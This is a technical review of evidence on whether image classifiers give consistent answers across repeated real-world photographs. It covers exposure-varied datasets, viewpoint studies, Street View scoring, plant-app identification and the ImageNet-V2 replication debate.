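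Baek and colleagues also used ImageNet-ES to test whether training on computed distortions helps with real photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 further on a small set of ImageNet pictures, using only crops and similar changes in framing. It scored 51.0% on the matching part of ImageNet-C and 49.6% on the screen photographs. Adding a range of strong computed distortions raised the ImageNet-C score to 57.4%, but the score on the screen photographs was 49.1%. Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs from the studio instead raised accuracy on the screen photographs to 55.8%, with an ImageNet-C score of 51.8%. Training on computed distortions therefore did not help with real exposures. The gain from studio photographs may be partly specific to that studio, since the test used the same camera and screen.

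### Repeated shots that look the same

The five automatic shots of each scene are most like someone pressing the button several times. Baek and colleagues took five because the camera may choose different settings each time. But both of their papers and *Measurement Plasticity* report only average accuracy over these shots, so readers can't tell how often a model's answers differed within a set of five.

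The two collections are public and contain 10,000 such sets of five, 4,000 from the screen and 6,000 from the prints. Anyone could run a classifier on them and calculate the disagreement rate. This would also provide the baseline missing from the phone experiment, although only for one camera.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) come closer to an answer in *SNAP* by photographing real objects instead of pictures. They arranged two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or keyboards, on a table covered in grey cloth. They photographed 100 such scenes from a tripod under bright and dim light, using every available combination of a wide range of camera settings, and kept 37,558 photographs. Many combinations give the same brightness. For example, halving the exposure time while doubling the ISO leaves brightness unchanged. These photographs look almost alike, although noise and depth of focus can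 differ slightly.

The researchers grouped photographs of the same scene that had the same brightness and tested 23 classifiers on them. Within each group, they divided the standard deviation of a classifier's accuracy score by its mean and called the classifier inconsistent if the result was above 1. Even the five most accurate classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups, and some others were inconsistent on more than 20%. The inconsistency remained when the photographs were well exposed.

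This score is not a disagreement rate, and it probably misses many failures. If each answer counts as 1 or 0 and a model is right on a share *p* of a group, the ratio is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)) / *p* = √((1 − *p*)/*p*),

which is above 1 only if *p* is less than one half. A model that is right on six of ten near-identical photographs would therefore pass as consistent. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers must be at least as large as the published figure and could be much larger. SNAP is still the clearest evidence here that small differences between real exposures change answers, because neither a screen nor a print comes between the camera and the object.

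### Choosing camera settings for the model

If a classifier fails on one photograph of a scene and succeeds on another, a camera could take both and use the better one. Lens, the method in the 2025 paper by Baek and colleagues, photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the photograph that the model classifies with the highest confidence. It needs no labels and leaves the model unchanged. The table compares Lens with other ways of choosing a setting and gives the average accuracy of the 12 models in percent.

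| Choice of setting | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random choice among 27 | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Best single setting for all models and scenes | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each model and picture | 95.4 | 77.3 |

The third and fifth rows are limits that a real camera might not reach, because the researchers needed the correct labels to choose these settings. On the prints, Lens was only 1.5 points better than one well-chosen fixed setting. Most of its advantage over automatic exposure there could therefore come from correcting a generally unsuitable exposure, not from adapting to each scene.

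The models' answers also varied between photographs of the same picture. The last row counts a picture as correct if the model is right on at least one of its 27 photographs. For the prints, 77.3% of pictures were correct by this measure, but the models labeled only 21.4% of the individual photographs correctly. A model can be right on all 27 photographs for at most 21.4% of pictures, so it must be right on some and wrong on others for at least 77.3 − 21.4 = 55.9% of pictures. For the screen, the minimum is 29.8%. These are averages over the 12 models, and many of the failures involve photographs that are far too dark or too bright.

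Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, which is too slow for a moving subject. Using only the 18 quickest settings reduces this to 0.16 seconds. With these settings, the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a small network, barely changed on the screen, from 77.8% to 78.6%. It fell from 39.6% to 31.4% on the plastic prints, which are less suited to short exposures than a glowing screen.

Lens can also choose a photograph on which the model is confidently wrong. Im and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing the model's internal responses with its typical responses to ImageNet pictures. Their method keeps the five photographs that match best and uses cropping and mirroring to produce 64 versions of each, including the original. It then selects the 3% of these versions on which the model is least uncertain and uses the label that most of them receive. With a version of CLIP, the method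 raised accuracy from 52.6% with automatic exposure to 87.9% on the screen, and from 39.5% to 67.3% on the prints. Lens reached 84.4% and 64.7% with the same model, so the more elaborate method added about three points, about two of which came from using five photographs instead of one.

In the same experiments, Im and colleagues tested whether software could make up for a poor exposure afterwards, although brightening a black patch can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded. They added computed changes in hue, saturation and brightness to seven methods that adjust a model's predictions at test time. All seven became less accurate on the screen photographs.

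### Real and rendered changes of viewpoint

Viewpoint is harder to isolate than exposure, because moving the camera usually also changes the background and the visible side of the object. ObjectNet, the best-known dataset of this kind, was not designed to separate these effects. According to Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, online workers used an app to photograph household objects with varied backgrounds, positions and viewpoints. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Its makers found that leading classifiers were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet.

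Borji suspected that clutter was part of the reason for the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet. ImageNet pictures often show a single object from close up, while an ObjectNet picture may show a banana on a crowded kitchen counter. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than in the original study. In a fairer comparison, which ran the full pictures and the boxes through the same code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. A large gap to ImageNet remained, but Borji also found that many ObjectNet photographs were hard for people to recognise. The original drop therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of viewpoint alone.

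In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) later tested 55 models on seven datasets of unusual images, including ObjectNet. Pre-training on more data helped considerably with such images, while adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of the datasets.

*Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) used a robotics dataset for a narrower test, in which an operator held real objects in front of a robot's camera and changed one thing at a time. In one kind of sequence, the operator moved the object away from the camera, and in another turned it at a steady speed while keeping the same face visible. When distance changed, most errors came in the second half of the sequence, when the object was far away and looked small. The paper attributes this to ImageNet's bias toward close-ups, which agrees with Borji's results. Distance matters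 for photo-sharing sites too, since one tourist may fill the frame with a statue that another photographs from across the square.

Rendered images allow precise control of viewpoint, but they are synthetic. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, tested classifiers on 12 random views of each object against a plain background. The share of objects that a classifier got right from at least one of the 12 views was much larger than the share of single views it got right. Part of this gap comes from having 12 attempts, so the gap exaggerates the effect of unusual angles.

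ImageNet-V is a harsher test because its 10,000 images show 3D objects from viewpoints that an attack method selected to cause errors. Liu and colleagues list it with ObjectNet among their "real-world" datasets, although its images are rendered from adversarial viewpoints. It can show that such viewpoints exist, but not how often photographers would happen to shoot from them.

### Flat pictures and extreme settings

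The obvious objection to the phone and ImageNet-ES experiments is that they photographed pictures rather than real scenes. When a camera moves to the left of a real teapot, the spout may hide part of the handle, but when it moves to the left of a screen showing the teapot, the same view only becomes narrower. Lamps also can't cast new shadows inside the picture. The 2024 ImageNet-ES paper acknowledges that a display does not reproduce the way light interacts with solid objects.

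With the same 1,000 pictures and automatic exposure, the 12 models averaged 59.8% accuracy on photographs of the screen and 34.2% on photographs of the prints. Because the medium affects accuracy this much, neither figure can be used to predict how much accuracy would be lost between two photographs of a real teapot. Rephotographing a picture does not always reduce accuracy. With the best manual setting on the screen, the large OpenCLIP model was 94.7% accurate, the same as on the original files, so exposure must explain most of its losses on the screen with automatic exposure.

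The other part of the objection is about the camera settings. Between the darkest and brightest of the 27 manual combinations, ISO changes by a factor of 64, exposure time by 250 and the area of the lens opening by about 10. Together these change brightness by a factor of about 160,000, and many of the photographs are nearly black or white. In a test by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 43 people saw the darkest SNAP photographs for a fifth of a second and did no better than chance. A classifier's failure on such a picture is little evidence about its robustness, and a human reviewer would have rejected the pair.

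People also seldom upload such pictures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the camera records of 44.7 million photographs in 13 widely used datasets, many of them from Flickr. The camera had set the exposure at least partly automatically for 72% of the photographs, and the photographer had set it by hand for 26%. Most of the photographs were probably well exposed. The records survive for only a small share of the images in these datasets, but they suggest that averages over all manual settings greatly overstate how unstable classifiers' predictions would be on pictures from a photo-sharing site.

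The objection is weaker against the five-phone experiment, which used the phones' normal processing, and against SNAP's groups of well-exposed photographs, which show real objects. Classifiers' answers still changed in both. But SNAP has only ten kinds of object, one camera and a plain background, and nothing in its scenes moves. If the subject were a dog on a bench, the dog could move between shots, and a second photographer would introduce a different camera and position.

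## Evidence from repeated photographs of one place or object

When tourists photograph the same fountain on different days, their pictures naturally differ in time, viewpoint and camera, which are the changes the 2019 proposal describes. Researchers have collected many such photographs, but mostly for purposes other than testing whether classifiers stay correct.

### No published test set of photograph pairs

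Searches by topic found no published test set for classifiers that uses separate photographs of the same place or object from Flickr, Wikimedia Commons or a similar site. One may still exist among the papers that cite Shankar and colleagues, since its makers might have described it in terms the searches missed. The follow-up work that is easy to find, such as the tests of CLIP and VITO, uses the video frames from Shankar and colleagues.

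Researchers have built collections of separate shots for other purposes. INRIA released the Holidays dataset with a paper on image search, and its makers took some of the pictures to test the effects of rotation, blur and changes in viewpoint or light. In *Trainspotting*, Chen and Snavely (2026) gathered 311,886 Wikimedia Commons photographs of 12,068 rigid objects, such as statues, ships and locomotives, to train models that reconstruct 3D shapes. The medians per object are seven photographers, six camera models and a time span of 12 years.

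This collection could supply much of what the proposed test needs. It gives the author and licence of every picture and the camera's estimated position relative to the object. A tester could use these to pick photographs that two people took from nearly the same angle, but would still have to add class labels and have people review the pairs. The collection has no animals and lacks many difficult photographs. Commons has 727 pictures of the locomotive *Flying Scotsman*, but the dataset includes only 370. The software dropped pictures that it could not match to the others, for example, or in which the locomotive filled too little of the frame. A classifier would probably fail more often on those pictures too.

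Chen and Snavely also found that a model that handles photographs from a single session well can do poorly on photographs taken by different people. VGGT-Ω, a network that estimates camera positions from a set of photographs, had learned about objects mostly from recordings each made in a single session. It scored 25 out of 100 for camera positions on objects from the new collection, and 81 after further training on other objects from that collection. The further training barely changed its results on conventional benchmarks. Estimating camera positions is a different task from naming objects, but the result suggests that a classifier that is stable across neighbouring video frames may not be stable across photographs by different people.

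### Unchanged streets in Google Street View

Tan's street images come from CityPulse, a dataset of Google Street View pictures taken at 757 roadside positions in five US cities between 2007 and 2023. Annotators inspected every picture and marked substantial redevelopment. In August 2026, two and a half years after the dataset's release, Google still served only 51% of the panoramas, so a test set that stores links instead of pictures can lose many of its images within a few years.

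The annotators had marked no redevelopment at 435 positions. For these, Tan took one north-facing and one south-facing view from each surviving panorama and paired each view with the one in the same direction from the next visit, which produced 4,648 pairs. Successive panoramas were a median of 1.4 metres apart.

Google's gemini-2.5-flash, a vision-language model from 2025, scored every image from 0 to 10 on 12 qualities, including how safe, lively, wealthy and green the street looked. The table shows the average difference between two scores.

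| What differed | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same file sent twice) | 0.01 |
| JPEG quality, 88 instead of 92 | 0.52 |
| Order of the 12 questions | 0.53 |
| Visit, at the same position and in the same direction | 0.80 |
| Position within the same city | 1.19 |

The first three rows come from 40 other street images. Tan's main result is that photographing an unchanged street again shifts its score by 0.80 points, two-thirds of the 1.19-point difference between two streets. The 1.19 figure compares averages over all the images from each position, and averaging removes noise. Two single images from different positions differ by 1.57 points, and the shift is about half of that. Tan chose the averages because the 1.57 figure already includes the variation between images of one street. By either measure, much of the apparent difference between two streets can come from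 the choice of photograph.

Long gaps between visits explain little of this difference, which was 0.75 points for visits less than a year apart and 0.91 points for visits four to eight years apart.

To find out how much of the variation came from the scoring, Tan had the model score both images of 200 pairs with the questions in several orders. The variance of the difference within a pair was 1.46 with one order and 0.90 with the average of four, which fits

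variance ≈ 0.71 + 0.75 / (number of orders).

With very many orders the second term disappears and 0.71 remains, about half of the original variance. This half depends on the photographs themselves.

Tan then tried to predict the differences from six statistics of each image, measuring haze, contrast, colour saturation, brightness, sharpness and the share of extremely bright pixels. None had a correlation above 0.19 with the change in any score. A statistical model that combined them with the time and season between visits explained at most 7.5% of the variance at positions not used to fit it. For 10 of the 12 qualities, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

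One reason is that no image statistic can predict the half of the variance that comes from the scoring. The six statistics also describe the whole image. Fog clearly changes them, but a van parked in front of a shop or a few more people on the pavement would probably hardly affect them, even though such details may well change how lively a street looks. Tan similarly found that reflections in a windscreen left all six statistics about the same. A tester who records only the overall light and sharpness of photograph pairs may therefore be unable to explain why a classifier fails on some of them.

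Street scores can't be compared directly with classification results, for two reasons. A street with fewer people in the second photograph may really look less lively, whereas a dog is still a dog, so part of the 0.80-point difference may not be error. A score can also change by half a point without any consequence, while a classifier's label changes only when another class overtakes the first. Converting Tan's differences into a disagreement rate would require knowing how close the classes were.

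In the study, identical files received nearly identical scores, but an invisible change in compression moved the scores by half a point, so sending a vision-language model the same file twice is not enough to measure its instability. Submitting both photographs in a pair at about the same time also matters, because the model's scores for identical requests differed by 0.58 points on average between two batches sent two months apart.

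Street View keeps the field of view constant, but contributors to photo-sharing sites use different lenses. To test the effect, Tan rendered each of 40 panoramas through a narrow and a wide virtual camera, modelled on a dashcam and an action camera. The model classified the street as physically changed in 23 of the 40 pairs, although both views in each pair came from the same panorama. When Tan gave both views nearly the same framing, the number fell to two. The views are computed, so this is a test of synthetic perturbations, but different lenses can cause the same difference in framing between two tourists' photographs.

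### Bronze dwarves on Wikimedia Commons

Kargın's collection of dwarf statue photographs is closer to the proposal, because many people took the photographs with their own cameras and chose to share them. The software's task is to retrieve another photograph of the same statue.

DINOv2's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 81.8% on the same photographs when the search excluded other pictures by the same photographer. It fell to 84.5% when Kargın instead removed the same number of pictures at random, so only 2.6 points of the loss came from the change of photographer, including any change in camera, viewpoint, date and habits.

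The table shows this loss and the gap between camera and phone photographs for four models. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2 is a newer model that, like CLIP, learned from pictures and text.

| Model | Accuracy without the photographer's other pictures (%) | Points lost to the change of photographer | Points lost on phone photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
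| DINOv2 | 81.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 75.0 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| CLIP | 54.1 | 13.2 | 15.6 |

DINOv3's loss of 1.7 points is within the margin of error, so it may not depend on the photographer at all.

The last column compares 51 phone photographs with 1,565 camera photographs, this time with all other pictures available for matching. DINOv2 identified 45 of the 51, about three fewer than expected from its 93.5% accuracy on camera photographs, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. A simple 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on phone photographs runs from about 77% to 95%, which includes 93.5%. CLIP identified 35, about eight fewer than expected from its 84.2% accuracy on camera photographs. Its interval runs from 55% to 80% and excludes 84.2%, so chance is a less likely explanation for CLIP's gap.

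Kargın warns that the phone results come from very few photographs and have no margins of error, and that phone users may have photographed different statues or worked differently from the other contributors. Both groups had about the same number of matching pictures, so that does not explain the gap in accuracy. Another 75 photographs had no record of the device, and accuracy on these was similarly low, at 89.3% for DINOv2 and 65.3% for CLIP. Some of these may be phone pictures, but the lower accuracy may also have more to do with the contributors than with their phones.

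Software that retrieves the wrong dwarf has made an error, but a classifier that only has to recognise a statue would label both dwarves correctly, so retrieval errors do not translate into classification errors. Retrieval also gets harder as a collection grows, and DINOv2 lost about 0.8 points each time the number of statues doubled. CLIP's weak results here are consistent with its good results on video frames. Captions seldom identify which of several hundred dwarves a picture shows, so training on them probably did little to help CLIP tell the statues apart.

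Kargın's random removal of pictures is worth copying in a classification test. A classifier may give the two photographs in a pair different labels more often when two photographers took them than when one did, but the two groups of pairs may also show different objects. A fair comparison would use the same objects in both groups.

### Several photographs of one plant

On nature apps such as iNaturalist and Pl@ntNet, a user can attach several pictures of one organism to a single record, called an observation, so the pictures already share a label. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025), a report on an annual identification contest, describes a collection of 113,205 plant pictures in 41,794 observations, or about 2.7 pictures each. In each observation, one person photographed one plant on one day. However, according to *Flowers, leaves or both?*, 77.5% of Pl@ntNet's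 early observations had only one picture, so fewer than a quarter could supply a pair.

Two pictures in the same observation are often not near-duplicates, because one may show a flower and the other the bark. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) mentions observations with pictures of footprints, feces or habitat instead of the animal. *BioCLIP 2* (2025), which introduced a model for identifying species, describes close-ups mixed with pictures of the surroundings, and observations with several species under one label.

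The contest data can be used to avoid this problem, since every picture is also labelled with one of seven view types, such as flower, leaf or stem. A tester could select two flower pictures from the same observation and have people check that they look alike. These pairs would mainly test robustness to changes in viewpoint, because the photographer is the same and the camera probably is too.

No consistency figures for such pairs have turned up, but several studies measured how much combining pictures of the same plant improves identification. *LifeCLEF Plant Identification Task 2014* (2025) reports that combining them raised one method's score in the 2014 contest from 0.456 to 0.471. *LifeCLEF Plant Identification Task 2015* (2025) found improvements for every method it compared, but these were also modest.

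*Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* (Wanigasinghe, Haughland and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated photographs of individual plants in 54 small plots in Alberta. Botanists marked the plants, and a second team photographed each one several times with phones, producing 5,291 photographs of 119 species. The researchers submitted each photograph separately to the recognition models behind iNaturalist and the plant app Flora Incognita. They then averaged each species' scores over two to eight photographs of a plant and took the species with the highest average as the identification.

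| App | Accuracy per photograph (%) | Accuracy per plant, photographs combined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| Flora Incognita | 79.2 | 80.9 |

The paper does not report how often photographs of one plant received different answers, but the gain implies a minimum. If one species has the highest score in every photograph of a plant, it also has the highest average. Combining photographs can therefore correct an answer only where the separate answers differed. If every plant had the same number of photographs, iNaturalist's gain of 6 points would mean that its answers differed for at least 6% of plants. The true share is probably much higher, because combining photographs lowered iNaturalist's accuracy on 19 species while raising it on 82. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper reports separate gains of 8.6 to 21.3 points for grasses, herbs, shrubs and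 trees, which are hard to reconcile with an overall gain of 6.

These differences are not necessarily failures of natural robustness, because the team deliberately photographed different parts of each plant. A botanist might also be unable to name a grass from the back of a leaf.

Balauca, Garai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Museum Exhibits using Vision-Language Reasoning*, ran a similar test with museum objects. They asked their models about 22,000 questions on some 5,000 exhibits, first with the usual front view and then with a picture from another angle. Their best model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 46.1% to 44.9%, and they concluded that the models are stable when the viewpoint changes. These averages don't establish that, because the model could have been right on exactly one of the two views for anywhere from 1.2% to 91% of the questions. Publishing the paired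 answers would show the actual share.

### What photographers choose to upload

A photo-sharing site contains only the pictures that people chose to post, and classifiers may fail more often on the ones people deleted. Kargın argues that even phone pictures on Commons are deliberate photographs rather than snapshots, so the phone gap is a lower bound on the loss for casual pictures. The loss for casual pictures is plausibly larger, but DINOv2's gap of about three photographs is too uncertain to serve as a lower bound.

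The Alberta photographs give a better idea of how much selecting good pictures could raise measured accuracy, because the team kept its poor pictures and rated the quality of every picture. iNaturalist was 15 to 23 points more accurate on high-quality pictures than on the rest. Flora Incognita did about equally well on high- and average-quality pictures. Testing on photographs from a site where people post only their best pictures could therefore make iNaturalist's model look much more reliable than it is, with less effect on Flora Incognita's.

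Curation by others can have a similar effect. *Plant image identification application demonstrates high accuracy in Northern Europe* reports that Flora Incognita did as well on single pictures from an Estonian database as in the field, where people often took several pictures of a plant. The paper attributes this to the curators having kept pictures that experts could identify.

An invented example shows how selection affects a pair score. Suppose that a classifier fails on 5% of sharp photographs and 25% of blurred ones, and that one shot in five is blurred. Over all shots, it fails on

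0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.

If a classifier fails on 9% of photographs and its failures are independent, it is right on exactly one photograph in 2 × 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 16.4% of pairs. If people delete every blurred shot, the failure rate on the site is 5%, and the classifier is right on exactly one photograph in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the pairs there.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry". But this method finds pictures that somebody described as blurry, which may not be typical of the blurred photographs people take.

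Selection can also make posted pairs harder. Someone who takes ten similar pictures of a cathedral may post one and a close-up of the door, because two nearly identical pictures would bore visitors. The posted pictures then differ more than two consecutive shots would. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the site, and could differ between a photographer's Flickr portfolio and an iNaturalist observation, where the user mainly wants to identify the plant.

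Some collections largely avoid the problem. Street View cars take pictures along their route whether or not the result is attractive. Qualinet's *California-ND* keeps one person's photographs in their original sequence as far as possible. A tester could extend this approach by asking volunteers for all their shots of a scene, including unposted ones, and comparing a classifier's disagreement rate on posted and unposted pairs. This would measure the effect of selection directly, although people may be reluctant to share private pictures.

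## Evidence from new Flickr test sets without pairs

Much of what researchers know about how classifiers perform on new Flickr photographs comes from test sets of unrelated pictures. The best known is ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 pictures that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019. Because it has no near-duplicate pairs, researchers can use it to measure a model's accuracy but not how often the model labels two near-duplicates differently. Researchers still disagree about why models do worse on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet validation set, and testing models on pairs could resolve part of that dispute.

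### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. They often tuned a model's settings to raise its score on these pictures, so some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting this one test, a problem called adaptive overfitting. To check, Recht and colleagues repeated the original procedure for building the test set. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and showed grids of 48 pictures, each for a single class, to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers selected every picture that contained the class, and at least ten workers saw each picture.

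The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The group estimated how selection frequencies were distributed among the old pictures of each class, drew ten new pictures per class to match, and removed incorrect ones by hand. Every model was less accurate on the result:

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
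| NASNet-A, large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (no neural network) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

The paper gives the range of the drops as 11 to 14 points, although NASNet-A lost only 10.3. With 10,000 pictures the margin of error is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain the losses. The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line describes the results well:

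acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. A model with 80% on the old set should get about 68.6% on the new one, a loss of 11.4 points, and a model with 60% should lose 13.6. The line works less well at the bottom, where it predicts 18.8% for the Fisher vectors instead of 24.1%. The group got a better fit after converting the accuracies to a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%.

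The slope is evidence against the kind of overfitting the group was looking for. If newer models' gains came from tuning on the old pictures, each extra point of accuracy on those pictures should bring less than a point on new ones. It brought 1.11 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 1.19. Recht and colleagues note that this does not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new pictures by about the same amount.

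### Fourteen points from one pool of candidates

The group mainly suspected the choice of pictures. They built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, this time selecting pictures that more workers had recognised. Each set again had ten pictures per class, and the labels were again checked by hand.

| How the group chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
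|---|---|---|
| To match the old pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The old validation pictures averaged 0.71 in the same experiment. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the strictest and loosest choices, which is roughly the whole range among the convolutional networks tested, apart from AlexNet and a few small networks of similar accuracy. A claim such as "classifiers lose 12 points on new photographs" therefore depends heavily on a detail of data cleaning.

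It is less clear what selection frequency measures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that workers judged only whether a picture contained one named class, without knowing the other classes. When the researchers repeated this task with other plausible labels, nearly 40% of ImageNet pictures had another label that workers selected at least as often as the official one. A picture may have a low selection frequency because the object is small or hidden, or because few workers recognize a particular breed of terrier, and a high selection frequency does not guarantee that the label names the right breed.

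The same choice would affect a set of near-duplicate pairs. If reviewers keep only pairs in which everyone instantly recognises the dog in both shots, classifiers will probably be more accurate on them and more often give both shots the same label. A tester should therefore publish each photograph's selection frequency as well as the reviewers' verdict on the pair.

### The reply about noisy votes

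In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued that the new pictures did not really match the old ones, because ten votes measure a picture's selection frequency only roughly. They gave the analogy of a pile of rigged coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. Suppose someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads each time, about one in 1,024. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time in the next ten flips.

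Flickr search results contain many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. If a picture from each source gets the same high score from ten workers, the Flickr picture's score is more likely to be too high by chance. Errors in the votes average out to zero over all pictures, but choosing pictures with high scores favors those whose errors raised their scores.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. Let the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetrical hump around 50%, and those of ImageNet a Beta(3, 2) distribution, which leans towards higher values. Matching with *n* votes per picture then produces a mixture. A share

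*n* / (*n* + 4)

of it is distributed like ImageNet and the rest like the unfiltered candidates. With ten votes, 29% of the new set is still like the raw search results, and with 40 votes 9% is.

The group then collected 40 new votes for each ImageNet-V2 picture and for a sample of the old pictures. Average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% for the old and 73% for the new, so the new pictures went from two points above the old ones to 4.5 points below. Both figures rose, probably because the second experiment admitted only workers with a good record. The bias also appears in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those votes per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

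To estimate how much of the gap comes from the mismatch, they gave more weight to new pictures with high selection frequencies until the frequencies in the two sets matched. Without any correction for noise in the 40 votes, this reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. They then corrected for the bias this noise causes with the jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one vote at a time, and the gap fell to 4.6 points. A third method, which models the true selection frequencies directly, left a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By that estimate, unequal selection frequencies account for about 70% of the original gap.

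Even the remaining 3.6 points may be too high. Some workers select more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the correction does not account for this. The old pictures had also passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart and possibly by different standards, whereas the new ones had passed only the second. However, the correction weakens the case against overfitting. The slope of the line falls from 1.13 in this group's analysis to 1.01, give or take 0.09, so it is no longer evidence that newer models gain more on new pictures than on old ones.

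Near-duplicate pairs would avoid this bias if both photographs came from the same pool and their order were random, because noisy votes would then affect both equally. The bias would return if a tester used an ImageNet picture as the anchor and relied on a few votes to find an equally clear match on Flickr.

### People on both test sets

If the new pictures are harder, people might also make more mistakes on them. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people name the object in 1,000 pictures from each set, shuffled together. They trained on other ImageNet pictures, wrote a guide to easily confused classes, and could look at 100 examples of every class while they worked. They spent a median of 26 seconds per picture.

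The researchers accepted any correct label when a picture had several. Three of the researchers had spent three months checking 182,597 labels that 72 models had predicted for about 40,000 pictures. The table compares the five people with three networks, two of which use training methods called AdvProp and FixRes. The FixRes network was also trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | Old pictures (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Old, objects only (%) | ImageNet-V2, objects only (%) |
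|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Accepting several labels reduced the models' accuracy losses from 11–14 points to 5–8, so the single official label had caused some of the original drop. Every person lost less than one point. People struggled mainly with animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, four of the five people lost half a point or less, while the FixRes network lost 5.9 points.

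All five people helped write the paper, and three of them had seen the test pictures while checking labels. Those three waited six months before the experiment so that they would forget the pictures. The other two, D and E, had never seen the pictures and did about equally well on both sets. With 1,000 pictures per set, one person's true drop in accuracy could still be two or three points, but all five would be unlikely to show drops so close to zero if people's accuracy fell as much as the models' does.

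This seems to conflict with the finding that workers select the new pictures less often, but the tasks were very different. The workers scanned grids of 48 pictures for a small payment, and many had probably never heard of some classes. Someone scanning a grid may miss a half-hidden spotlight that a trained person would notice after studying the picture for half a minute. The new pictures can therefore be harder to recognise at a glance but still recognisable on closer study.

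Labelling times partly support this reading. On pictures people labelled in a median of 60 seconds or less, the FixRes network lost 3.9 points instead of 5.9, and ResNet-50 lost 7.2 instead of 8.5. Pictures that take people a long time therefore explain some of the models' loss, but not most of it.

### Effective robustness in 204 models

The straight line makes it possible to ask whether any model loses less than its accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues turned this into a score. They fitted a curve β to 78 standard models, so that β(*x*) is the accuracy a standard model with accuracy *x* on the old pictures should reach on the new ones. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

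ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the old set and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. By the formula of Recht and colleagues, a model with 80% on the old pictures should get 68.6% on the new ones. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

A training method can raise this score while lowering a model's accuracy on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes the model's accuracy on the new set. A useful method should improve both scores.

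They tested 204 models in 213 conditions. On ImageNet-V2, the standard models lay almost exactly on the curve, and training methods designed for robustness hardly moved models off it. Most of the accurate models that were exceptions were trained on far more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. More data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures scored −0.23. Cutting the usual training set to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

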